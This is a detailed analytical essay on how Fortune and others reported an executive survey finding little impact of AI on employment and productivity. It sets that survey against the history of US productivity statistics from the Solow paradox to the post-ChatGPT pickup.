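*Fortune* ran the article under the headline "Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment or productivity". Most of the respondents were not CEOs. In the British panel, Yotzov and colleagues count 14% as chief executives and 64% as finance chiefs. If the same split held in all four countries, about 800 of the nearly 6,000 respondents would be chief executives. The number may be higher, because the German panel accepts firms with a single employee, where the boss is more likely to fill in the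 form. But "thousands" would require at least a third of all respondents to be chief executives. The text of Rogelberg's article correctly describes them as chief executives, finance chiefs and other executives.

"No impact" was by far the most common answer, but the average effect on productivity was a small gain. "Admitted" is also an odd word, because the executives were answering a routine central bank questionnaire.

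Rogelberg's "nearly 90%" is a fair reading of the paper. Yotzov and colleagues do not explain why their February abstract gave "over 80%", but that figure may be the share of firms that answered "no impact" to both questions. That share must be between about 79% and 89%, since 11% of firms reported an effect on productivity and fewer than 10% reported one on employment. The revised abstract's "nine in ten" is right for each question on its own.

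The second half of the headline was that all this "has economists resurrecting a paradox from 40 years ago". Slok is the only economist Rogelberg quotes invoking Solow, and nothing in the text of Slok's note suggests that the survey prompted it.

The headline also leaves out the forecasts, which the executives gave in the same questionnaire. Yotzov and colleagues made this connection clearer when they revised the abstract, changing "firms predict sizable impacts" in February to "these same executives predict sizable effects" in March. They also changed "little impact" to "little own-firm impact". In the introduction, they had written that the impact of AI "has been small so far", and they changed this to say that most executives "report small effects thus far". These edits separate what AI has done from what executives believe it has done at their own firms, a distinction the headline omits.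 But the revision is inconsistent, because later in the paper they still write that AI has had little impact on employment and only a small positive one on productivity.

When they do discuss national productivity, they start from the forecasts, not the answers about the past. In February they wrote that the expected gain could imply a reversal of the long decline in productivity growth in many advanced economies. In March they wrote, more cautiously, that it would be a sizable improvement on a long period of weak growth.

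The revised introduction also adds that AI is hard to forecast because conditions are changing too fast for recent trends to be reliable. Some observers think that AI will transform work faster than any earlier technology, and Yotzov and colleagues note that this view "argues for caution in forming predictions grounded mainly in historical analogies". They propose instead to ask executives about their own firms and add up the answers. Their warning plainly applies to forecasts of AI's gains based on what happened with computers, though they do not present it as a reply to the press.

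### Later versions and other readings

Two days after publication, Rogelberg's article topped *Fortune*'s list of most popular stories. On 19 April the magazine ran it again under a new date, as *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026). It had dropped the word "just" from the headline and changed "new data" to "data". A note at the end gave the February date. But the text still referred to "last week's jobs report", which was by then more than two months old, and a reader could easily have taken the survey for new evidence.

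Rogelberg added two studies to the April version. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers, people who used up to three AI tools reported being more productive, while those who used four or more reported a sharp fall in productivity. The other study, led by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, used internet browsing data from 200,000 American households. It found that generative AI made online chores such as planning a trip or looking for a job between 76% and 176% more efficient, and that people spent the time they saved with friends or watching television. This finding fits Solow's remark better than the executive survey does, because the benefit is real but does not appear in productivity statistics, which exclude unpaid chores.

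In July, Rogelberg wrote about Slok again in *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026). The argument was now about share prices, with a warning that a "painful repricing" of markets was possible.

Other publications interpreted the same paper differently. On 20 February the trade publication AI News (2026) described the main finding as "more constructive than many expected", and attributed the small effects to the early phases of deployment "rather than a failure of the technology". The survey cannot show whether that explanation is right, because an executive whose firm is two years away from a large gain and one whose firm will never see a gain would both have ticked "no impact". The human-resources site People Matters, covering the March revision, called the central finding "stark" and presented it as a challenge to the belief in boardrooms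 and markets that AI was already transforming efficiency.

AI News and People Matters drew opposite conclusions but changed the result in the same way. AI News reported "no measurable change" in headcount, and People Matters reported "no measurable impact" on employment. The word "measurable" suggests that someone had measured the effect, but the executives had only given their opinion.

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which had issued the working paper, published a more even-handed account in May. Its *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* began with how widely firms use AI and presented the past effects alongside the forecasts. The Atlanta Fed had done much the same on 24 March, when it posted a summary of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues with the original abstract. Official websites therefore carried both the "over 80%" and "nine in ten" figures that spring.

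### Two Federal Reserve speeches

On 17 February, the day of Rogelberg's first article, two officials of the US Federal Reserve gave speeches that drew on the same history. Michael Barr, a member of its governing board, spoke to business economists in New York. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), he quoted Solow's sentence and added that firms had needed to learn how to fit computers into their business. The Federal Reserve released the text at 12:45 p.m., 47 minutes before the time on *Fortune*'s article, so Barr did not take the quotation from there.

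Barr had just told his audience that productivity growth had been high for five years, starting with the pandemic. He said a shortage of workers had led firms to invest in labour-saving technology, and a wave of new businesses had added competition. He thought AI might have helped recently, but its use was still too modest to have done much. Barr took from Solow the idea that gains can take time to arrive, but his account lacked the slow productivity growth that makes up half of Solow's paradox.

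Barr also considered a later surge uncertain. He thought the evidence so far best fitted gradual adoption, with productivity growth eventually comparable to that of the late 1990s or stronger. But he also described a future in which AI stalls for lack of training data, electricity or capital, and businesses that see no quick improvement lose interest. Any boost to productivity would then be modest and fade.

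Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cited the executive survey and McKinsey's in the published version of a speech she gave in San Jose, *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026), as evidence that even firms that find AI useful see few transformative gains. She did not mention Solow, though she cited David's essay on the computer and the dynamo. She mainly compared AI to electricity, which took nearly a century to go from the first experiments to transforming the economy, because factories had to be redesigned around it. She likened banks that use AI to check loan applications to a factory owner who replaces a steam engine with an electric motor but leaves the factory floor as it was.

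Daly's other example, from the mid-1990s, fits less well with *Fortune*'s comparison because managers saw the productivity gains before the statisticians did. Firms were spending heavily on computers, but the official figures showed little improvement in productivity. Alan Greenspan, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, distrusted those figures, partly because of what executives were telling him. Shops were using inventory software to hold less stock, and trucking companies were using satellite positioning to avoid running trucks empty. Revised data later showed that productivity growth had started to pick up before 1995.

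If managers usually notice first, then nine in ten reporting no effect is a discouraging but not decisive sign for anyone who expects a surge soon. Greenspan was looking for promising examples, and a representative survey in 1996 might also have found that most firms had seen nothing. The 11% who reported an effect in the 2026 survey may be the closest equivalent to the executives he listened to. Daly said it might be too early to see results, or that generative AI might be useful without being the invention that reorganises the economy.

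### From "no impact" to a later surge

Rogelberg never fully sets out the reasoning that leads from the survey to a repeat of the computer era. Executives report no effect of AI at their firms, and a reader has to infer from this that AI has not yet made those firms more productive. The reader then has to accept that if firms are no more productive, the national statistics cannot contain any gain from AI, and that since the gains from computers appeared in those statistics after 1995, the gains from AI will too, some years from now.

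Executives can overlook small gains, so their answers do not prove that there were none. The answers also do not show whether national productivity is growing slowly, which was Solow's complaint, because productivity can grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

The result is also hard to call a paradox. Solow's puzzle was that the productivity figures did not show what people felt was happening. If executives see no gains from AI and the national statistics show none, the two agree. A closer parallel to 1987 would be a survey in which most executives reported large gains while national productivity growth stayed low.

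The expectation of a later surge depends on the precedent of computers, because a technology that raises productivity late looks the same at first as one that never does. The executives' forecasts are separate evidence, but of a smaller gain. American executives, the most optimistic of the four groups, expect AI to add about 0.75 percentage points a year to sales per employee, half the 1.5-point acceleration that Rogelberg cites for computers.

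## US productivity statistics in the computer era

American labour productivity growth fell from 2.9% a year to 1.1% after 1973, according to both Triplett and *Fortune*. Triplett, who used Labor Department data from 1998, also found that total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9% a year to 0.2%.

The two falls are almost equal, at 1.8 and 1.7 percentage points, so nearly all of the slowdown in labour productivity came from TFP. American firms kept buying equipment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, rising capital per hour added 0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth from 1960 to 1973 and 1.0 points from 1973 to 1981, while TFP growth fell from 2.0% a year to zero between the two periods.

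### Why the published figures differ

Solow's readers in 1987 would have seen slightly different numbers. In *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, Baily and Gordon (1988) reported that output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.45% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 0.84% from 1973 to 1987. They put the slowdown in both labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) at more than 1.5 percentage points, although their table shows a TFP slowdown of 1.46 points. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gave a larger fall in labour productivity growth, from 3.4% to 1.2%.

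The table sets these figures beside later ones. The Congressional Budget Office's *Labor Productivity* (2007) estimated trend growth, and the Federal Reserve published averages with data to 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth* covers the years to 2008. The newest TFP figures come from two of the Bureau's indexes on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* was updated in March 2026, and *Private Business Sector* includes farms. The TFP rates in the FRED rows were calculated from those indexes, and the Bureau's rows combine some of its shorter periods. All rates are percentages a year.

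| Measure | Source | Data from | 1948–73 | 1973–95 | 1995–2004 | After 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, business | Baily and Gordon | 1988 | 2.94 | 1.02 (to 1987) | | |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm | Baily and Gordon | 1988 | 2.45 | 0.84 (to 1987) | | |
| Labour productivity | Triplett | 1998 | 2.9 | 1.1 (after 1973) | | |
| Labour productivity | Issues in Science and Technology | late 1990s | 3.4 | 1.2 (to 1996) | | |
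| Labour productivity, trend | Congressional Budget Office | 2007 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 (1996–2006) | |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2009 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 (1995–2005) | 1.7 (2005–08) |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm | Federal Reserve | 2017 | 3.19 | 1.53 | 3.15 (1996–2003) | 1.39 (2004–16) |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2021 | 2.9 | 1.5 (to 1997) | 3.3 (1997–2005) | 1.4 (2005–18) |
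| TFP, nonfarm | Baily and Gordon | 1988 | 1.68 | 0.22 (to 1987) | | |
| TFP | Triplett | 1998 | 1.9 | 0.2 (after 1973) | | |
| TFP | Issues in Science and Technology | late 1990s | 2.2 | 0.3 (1979–94) | | |
| TFP, nonfarm | FRED | 2026 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 (to 2019) |
| TFP, business | FRED | 2025 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 (to 2019) |

Much of the disagreement between the figures comes from whether they include farms. In the decades after the war, people were leaving farms for more productive work, which raised average productivity. In Baily and Gordon's figures, including farms adds half a percentage point a year to growth before 1973 but only about 0.2 points afterwards, so the slowdown looks larger. The 3.4% in *Issues in Science and Technology* probably includes farms, because the TFP growth it gives for the same period, 2.2%, is close to the current figure with farms. The Federal Reserve's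 3.19% is labelled "nonfarm", but it exceeds the Bureau's nonfarm figure by about as much as including farms would add, so the label may be wrong.

The choice of years also affects the average. *Issues in Science and Technology* gives the later rate as 1.2% twice, once for 1979 to 1997 and once for 1973 to 1996. One of these is probably a mistake, since growth was slowest from 1973 to 1979 and leaving those years out should raise the average.

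Statisticians also revise old figures when they get better price data or widen their definition of output. In 1999, they began to count software as investment. Later data put nonfarm labour productivity growth between 1973 and 1995 at about 1.4% a year, compared with Triplett's 1.1% for the years after 1973. The slowdown that *Fortune* describes as a fall of 1.8 percentage points is now closer to 1.4 percentage points.

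Three decades of revisions have hardly changed the estimate of total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1973 and 1987. The current nonfarm index puts it at 0.2% a year, almost exactly the rate that Baily and Gordon reported at the time. If Solow meant TFP, as Triplett believed, the revisions do not explain away the slow growth he saw.

### The slowdown came before the computers

Economists usually date the slowdown to 1973, and the statistical tests behind the Federal Reserve's periods find a break in that year. But there were earlier signs. Baily and Gordon point out that William Nordhaus published a paper called "The Recent Productivity Slowdown" in 1972. In the current index, nonfarm TFP grew by 2.8% a year from 1960 to 1966, by 0.2% a year from 1966 to 1970, and then quickly again until 1973.

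Banks and airlines had mainframes in 1973, but few firms had much computing equipment. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, computers made up almost none of American firms' real investment in equipment in 1975, and more than 27% by 1996. Personal computers became a separate category in the investment statistics only in 1982. The economy had too little computing in 1973 for it to reduce national productivity growth by more than a percentage point.

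Productivity growth was slowest before the personal computer arrived and edged up as computers spread. The Bureau's 2009 figures for nonfarm labour productivity show growth of 1.2% a year from 1973 to 1979, 1.4% from 1979 to 1990 and 1.5% from 1990 to 1995. These dates rule out the impression *Fortune* gave that computers caused the slump.

These statistics don't show that computers had no effect. *Issues in Science and Technology* raises the possibility that growth would have been even slower without them, which the statistics can't measure. But the timing of the slowdown does support Griliches, who called it "not a computer problem". If something else slowed the economy, the remaining question is why computers did not speed it up again. There may simply not have been enough of them yet.

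### Proposed causes of the slowdown

Exporters roughly quadrupled the price of oil from late 1973, and nonfarm TFP fell by 3.4% in 1974. The price rise is the obvious explanation for the slowdown and could account for the sudden drop, but it is a poor explanation for why growth stayed low. Nordhaus had written about a slowdown before the price rose, and productivity growth did not return to its old rate when the price collapsed in 1986.

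The shift to services is a weak explanation for the slowdown after 1973 because it was gradual and began decades earlier. Productivity tends to grow slowly in services, so average productivity growth should fall as more people work in them. But Triplett notes that farming, mining, manufacturing and construction together already employed only 49% of American workers in 1940. In Baily and Gordon's figures, productivity growth outside manufacturing fell from 2.32% a year to 0.25% after 1973. Productivity had nearly stopped growing within that part of the economy, so the changing mix of industries was not the main reason for the slowdown.

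Manufacturing had meanwhile recovered, with labour productivity growing by 3.39% a year from 1979 to 1987, faster than before 1973. When Solow made his remark, in a review of a book about the decline of American factories, manufacturing was doing better than almost every other sector in the productivity statistics. Part of that recovery came from computer production, where statisticians had just begun to account for falling quality-adjusted prices.

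Griliches suspected a shortage of inventions, which is harder to test. TFP is a remainder, so it would fall if useful inventions became rarer, but also if regulation became more costly or measurement got worse. A related suggestion is that growth returned to normal after two unusually good decades, and the Federal Reserve's longer series gives this some support. Output per hour grew by 1.73% a year from 1890 to 1918, 2.73% in the 1920s, 1.78% from 1930 to 1947, and 3.19% from 1948 to 1973. The 1.53% that followed is low, but not far below the rates in two of the three periods before 1948. On this view, the puzzle is why growth was so fast after the war, and calling the later rate normal doesn't explain the slowdown without an account of what produced the faster growth.

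Baily and Gordon concluded that measurement error explained at most a third of the slowdown, or about 0.5 points out of 1.6. They made the same point as Triplett about timing, and added that an error affects national productivity only if it changes the measured output that final buyers receive. If statisticians undercount rail freight, for example, railways look less productive and the firms that ship goods by rail look more productive, but the national total stays the same. If they undercount holiday flights, the national total is too low. Baily and Gordon thought the most promising place to look for such errors was convenience. Longer shop opening hours, for example, use more labour and are valued by customers, but price indexes miss that value.

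Other proposed causes of the slowdown included tighter regulation and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. *Issues in Science and Technology* reported no consensus in the late 1990s, and Triplett wrote that the puzzle had "so far resisted all attempts at solution". Productivity growth also slowed in most other rich countries, which is evidence against a purely American cause.

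### The revival of 1995–2004

American productivity growth picked up at the end of 1995. Gordon (2000), in *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?*, put growth in output per hour in nonfarm private business at 1.42% a year from 1972 to 1995 and 2.73% from then until early 2000. Sources with more years of data put the average for the whole revival at about 3% a year, but give different end dates for it, ranging from 2003 to 2006.

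*Fortune*'s "1.5% increase in productivity growth" between 1995 and 2005 is about right as a rise in percentage points. It cannot be the growth rate of labour productivity, which was roughly 1.5% a year before the revival and again after it. The rise was 1.3 points in Gordon's early data, 1.4 in the Bureau's 2009 figures, 1.5 in the Congressional Budget Office's and 1.6 in the Federal Reserve's. *Fortune* (2016) gave growth of 1.6% a year for 1974 to 1994 and 2.8% for 1995 to 2004, a rise of 1.2 points. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, also gave nearly 3.0% for the revival. The 1.5% figure can also be mistaken for the growth rate of TFP, which was about 1.5% a year from 1995 to 2004, after a rise of 1.2 points.

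The revival in US labour productivity growth outlasted the boom in technology shares. Productivity grew by 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by 3.0% a year from 2000 to 2005, despite the crash in share prices and the 2001 recession. Estimating how much of the revival came from computers requires growth accounting.

By 1995, output per hour was about a quarter lower than it would have been if it had kept growing at its 1948 to 1973 rate. During the revival, it grew at about that rate again, so the gap stopped widening but did not close.

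### How it looked at the time

In December 1996, a year after productivity growth picked up, the *New York Times* published *Measured in Productivity Gains, The Computer Is a Disappointment* (Uchitelle, 1996). Uchitelle wrote that computers had failed to bring back the strong growth of earlier decades. Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist, told him that it was "a pipe dream" to expect them to.

The acceleration in US productivity in the second half of the 1990s is hard to see at first even in revised data, so observers at the time can't fairly be blamed for missing it. The labour productivity index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, which starts in 1987, grew by 2.1% in 1996, 1.9% in 1997 and more than 3% in 1998, after averaging 1.6% over the eight years before 1996. Output per hour had also jumped by 4.4% in 1992, but it then rose by only 0.2% in 1993 and 0.7% in 1994. Anyone who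 announced the payoff from computers after the 1992 figures would have been three years early.

By June 2000 opinion had shifted. Gordon told a Senate Budget Committee briefing that Solow's paradox was "now obsolete" and that "its inventor has admitted as much", citing another article by Uchitelle but not quoting Solow. Yet he went on to argue that the paradox survived in most of the economy, outside the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. He attributed about 0.5 percentage points of the recent productivity growth to the business cycle, since firms tend to get more from their workers when demand is strong. He expected productivity to grow more slowly over the next five years, but it grew faster.

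Solow was more guarded two years later, in *Interview with Robert Solow* (Clement, 2002), conducted for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. He said that the paradox had "dissipated in part", partly because productivity had grown faster and partly because economists understood better how people used computers. He thought it tempting and perhaps plausible, but "not a clear certainty", that the acceleration after 1995 was the computer "at last bearing fruit". He still did not know why computers had not had a visible effect earlier, but suggested that industry might have needed time to learn, or that firms might have wasted much of their early computing power.

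He saw no productivity miracle from the computer, and did not think it was yet comparable to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Even with computers, he thought growth over the next five to ten years would probably be no faster than between 1950 and 1970. His best guess was half a point to a point above the 1970s rate, or 1.7% to 2.2% a year based on the Bureau's figures for 1973 to 1979. That range was too low for the next three years and about right for the three after 2005.

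### The slowdown after 2004

Productivity growth fell again in the mid-2000s. John Fernald and two co-authors found in a chapter for a Cato Institute book that the fall came before the financial crisis. The current TFP index also shows this, with nonfarm TFP growth falling from 2.3% in 2004 to 1.5% in 2005 and less than 0.4% in both 2006 and 2007.

Official forecasters and commentators were again slow to notice the change in productivity growth. The *Economic Report of the President* (2007) described American productivity growth as remarkable, and the Congressional Budget Office's report of March 2007 showed a single trend of 2.9% a year through 2006. In 2021, the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that growth had fallen below its long-run average in 2006 and that many observers were "yet again surprised".

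Gordon and Sayed (2024) called the 2010s the slowest decade for productivity in recorded US history, with growth of 1.1% a year in the private business sector from 2010 to 2019. Syverson put the decade at about 1.5%. Some of the difference depends on the starting year, because productivity grew quickly in 2009 and 2010 as the economy came out of recession. Revisions probably explain some of it too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2017) reported growth of 1.1% a year from late 2007 to late 2016, and the Bureau (2026) now gives 1.5% for late 2007 to late 2019. Without revisions to the earlier years, productivity would have had to grow by about 2.6% a year after 2016 to produce that average. That is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's 2021 statement that growth remained "stubbornly low".

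These changes moved figures for years long past by several tenths of a point. The gain that executives attribute to AI so far, about 0.1 points a year, would be too small to distinguish from them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2021) mentions the view that productivity growth after the boom returned to its 1974–1995 rate. Growth was roughly 1.4% to 1.5% a year in both periods, which is consistent with that view. In *The slowdown in productivity growth and policies that can restore it* (2020), the Hamilton Project, a policy group at Brookings, likewise described half a century of weakening growth interrupted by one brief period of faster growth.

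### How long was the lag?

The length of the delay before US productivity growth revived in 1995 depends on the starting date. The revival came eight years after Solow's remark, thirteen years after statisticians gave personal computers their own category, and 44 years after the US Census Bureau took delivery of its first commercial computer in 1951. People who expect AI's gains to arrive late usually cite this revival as the precedent, but applying the delay to AI also requires a starting date for AI. Research on AI goes back to the 1950s, while ChatGPT dates from 2022. Depending on the dates chosen, the computer era is compatible with a surge next year or one in the 2060s.

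The computer era is also a precedent for a temporary boom. After 2004, firms kept buying computers, connected them to faster networks and gave employees smartphones, yet productivity growth fell back. Ten years at the faster rate left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the 1973 to 1995 rate. This large gain looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity, spread over a decade. Syverson writes that earlier general purpose technologies raised annual growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, which puts the computer boom among the stronger and shortest ones.

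The order of events also does not prove that computers caused the boom. A comparison with other countries, like the one Solow made with Japan, makes it hard to credit the revival to computers alone. According to the *Economic Report of the President*, productivity growth slowed in most other major industrial countries between 2000 and 2005, while in the United States it rose to about 3%, the fastest in the G7. Firms in those countries could buy the same computers, so access to the technology was not enough. They may have had fewer computers or used them less well, or something else may have helped US firms.

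## Productivity statistics since ChatGPT

American productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s. Unlike Solow, who was writing about a slowdown, economists today are arguing over what caused a pickup and whether AI contributed.

Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, puts growth in output per hour at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, against 1.5% in the 2010s. Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington research institute the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds a larger increase. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS, he puts growth at 2.4% a year since 2022, against 1.3% from 2013 to 2019.

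The annual figures for nonfarm business are less smooth. The 2021 to 2023 rates below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in March, and the 2024 and 2025 rates come from the bureau's August release.

| Year | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
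| 2024 | 3.0% | 2.9% | −0.1% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The pandemic makes productivity data from the early 2020s hard to interpret. Measured productivity jumped and then fell back, and Syverson thinks most of this was spurious. When restaurants and hotels closed, for instance, many jobs with low output per hour dropped out of the average, then returned when those businesses reopened.

Starting from the last quarter of 2019 avoids much of this problem. From then until the second quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.1% a year. That is faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, but equal to the average since 1947 and well below the roughly 3% a year of the computer boom.

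In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December it raised the figure to 2.4% because estimated GDP growth for the quarter had been revised from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

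None of this refutes Slok, who wrote only that AI had no visible effect in the data. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* notes that the US national accounts have no line item for AI. Economists have to infer its contribution from the size and timing of the productivity pickup, and they disagree about its size.

### Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case that AI was already raising productivity. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. According to Ma, Brynjolfsson based this estimate on the government's lower count of jobs added in 2025 and on forecasts that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter.

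A simple calculation gives the same answer. With a fourth quarter that strong, GDP would have ended 2025 about 2.8% higher than a year earlier. The revised gain of 181,000 jobs increased US payrolls, which totaled roughly 160 million, by about 0.1%. Output per job would therefore have grown about 2.7%.

productivity growth ≈ 2.8% − 0.1% = 2.7%

The job revision contributed less to this result than the press coverage suggested. Statisticians removed 403,000 jobs, about 0.25% of the total, and the same calculation with the old job count gives a little under 2.5%. Most of the estimate depended on GDP, and the fourth-quarter figure was a forecast of 3.7%. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the first official estimate, published on 20 February, was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. Using that figure lowers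 GDP growth over the year by about 0.6 percentage points and reduces the productivity estimate to 2.1%.

The official productivity figures were more favorable to Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7%, since they exclude general government and so most of the shutdown's direct effect. In March the Bureau reported that output per hour had risen by 2.8% between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. By August it had lowered this to 2.5%, still close to his estimate. But the usual calendar-year figure, which compares the average level in 2025 with the average in 2024, was well below his estimate, at 2.2% in March and 2.1% in August.

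Brynjolfsson's comparison with the past decade also obscures when growth picked up. By the usual annual measure, productivity growth slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025. Measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, it rose only slightly, from 2.3% to 2.5%. Neither series fits well with his view that the economy moved in 2025 from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", unless AI's contribution rose as another source of growth faded.

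The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than gains from using AI, may have driven GDP growth. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI. The infrastructure point is a fair objection to any argument from GDP. *The Economist* cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of growth in the first half of 2025. But construction adds to hours worked as well as output, so a building boom does not automatically raise output per hour. Much of the equipment is also imported. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, shows that in quarters when computer imports surged, they offset much of the contribution of AI-related investment to GDP.

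Brynjolfsson himself said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. Three more quarters of data have since appeared, with growth at annual rates of 0.8%, 2.1% and 4.9%. They support the view that the pickup has lasted, but not that it has strengthened.

### The St. Louis Fed's excess growth

The 1.9% of extra productivity growth that *Fortune* attributed to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis comes from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025). They used the average growth of output per hour from 2015 to 2019, 1.43% a year, as a baseline. From the fourth quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the second quarter of 2025, productivity grew by 2.16% a year. Total growth over those two and a half years was about 5.5%, compared with about 3.6% at the baseline rate. They put the difference at 1.89 percentage points.

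This calculation uses ChatGPT's release only as a starting date. The excess includes the effects of everything that made the period different from 2015 to 2019, including new businesses and the recovery from the 2022 slump. A researcher studying immigration or remote work could use the same number.

The result also depends heavily on the comparison period. If Bick and colleagues had used the 2.1% average since 1947, the excess would have been about 0.15 points. The late 2010s are the more natural choice, since the postwar decades had their own causes of fast growth, but nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown after 2022 without AI. Later revisions raised the growth estimates for 2024 and 2025, so the same method would now give a larger excess even though AI's effect has not changed.

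The St. Louis researchers separately estimated the effect of generative AI. They asked workers how much time it saved them, and the answers came to 1.6% of all American working hours. Using a standard model of production, they estimated that these savings had raised labour productivity by 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an earlier round put the gain at 1.1% by late 2024.

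SmartBrief writes that the 1.3% "aligns with" the official statistics. The similar size of the two numbers is weak confirmation, because the excess does not isolate AI's effect and the survey did not measure output. If both numbers were right, AI would account for about two-thirds of the excess. Time saved is also different from output gained, and American executives reported a gain in sales per employee that was less than a fifth as large.

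*The Economist* made a similar calculation for a single year. The share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. If AI makes those hours 15% to 30% more productive, as a review of studies in real workplaces found, the gain is 0.24% to 0.48%. The magazine rounded this to between 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points of growth and called it "almost certainly too generous", since it assumes workers put all the time they save to good use.

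### Whether the pickup came before AI

Four Federal Reserve Board staff economists doubt that AI caused the pickup in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that the pickup "appears mostly to predate the current AI innovations". They think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, but they expect it to become large and persistent.

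Output per hour in the business sector, including farms, rose by about 3.4% over the four quarters of 2023, 2.3% over those of 2024 and 2.5% over those of 2025. About half of the growth above 1.5% a year therefore came in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. In February 2024, only 5% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Some employees were surely using chatbots without their employers' knowledge, but it is hard to believe that they added almost two percentage points to national productivity growth in one year.

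Productivity growth was fastest when few firms used AI and has since settled at a lower rate, which suggests that AI was not the main cause of the pickup. Syverson dates the pickup to the middle of 2022, some months before ChatGPT, and notes that investment in AI was then still small relative to the economy. He says the timing better fits the recovery from the pandemic, when Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates, which may have moved workers into more productive firms.

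Timing is much weaker evidence about what has kept growth going. A burst of job changes should fade, and AI may have begun to contribute as the burst faded. By 2025, AI investment was clearly visible in the national figures, and adoption had sped up. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the pickup lasts. That is reasonable, but lasting growth would also make any other slow-acting cause more plausible, such as the businesses founded since 2020.

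### Hoarded labour

Luck argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed during 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. In his account, they later let this surplus shrink and produced the same output with fewer hours, which raised measured productivity without requiring new technology.

Luck notes that output has grown at about the same pace since 2022 as from 2013 to 2019, while annual growth in labour input has been about 1.3 percentage points lower. In the boom of the late 1990s, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. Luck thinks the present looks more like the recovery after 2009, when firms raised productivity by using fewer workers. He also finds that the industries that had kept the most surplus labour through 2021 slowed their growth in hours worked the most afterwards, and that none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries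 did so.

The national figures fit part of this account. In 2022, hours worked rose by 4.0% and output by only 2.5%, so firms were taking on labour faster than they were finding uses for it. Some of the strong growth in 2023 and 2024 was probably a recovery from that. But the figures contradict Luck's statement that hours are now falling. Hours rose by 0.4% in 2025 and by 0.2% over the year to mid-2026, so their growth has almost stopped.

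Hours can also grow slowly because fewer people are available to work. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), Huiyu Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, observes that unemployment has stayed near 4.1% since late 2024 even as job growth declined. She takes this as a sign that the supply of workers and the demand for them slowed together. *The Economist* adds that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low, which raises average productivity without making anyone more productive. When labour is scarce, technology could also raise output per hour without making total output grow faster, so Luck's comparison with the 1990s does not rule out a contribution from technology.

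Hoarding explains the ups and downs since 2020 better than it explains the whole pickup. Keeping surplus workers lowers productivity and letting them go raises it, so over a full cycle the two effects should roughly cancel. Yet productivity growth from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, a period that includes both, was 0.6 percentage points a year faster than in the previous cycle. Hoarding could explain this only if firms now had far less spare labour than in 2019. If Luck is right, productivity growth should soon fall back, because firms can shed the same surplus only once. It has not yet done so, and was 2.4% over the latest year.

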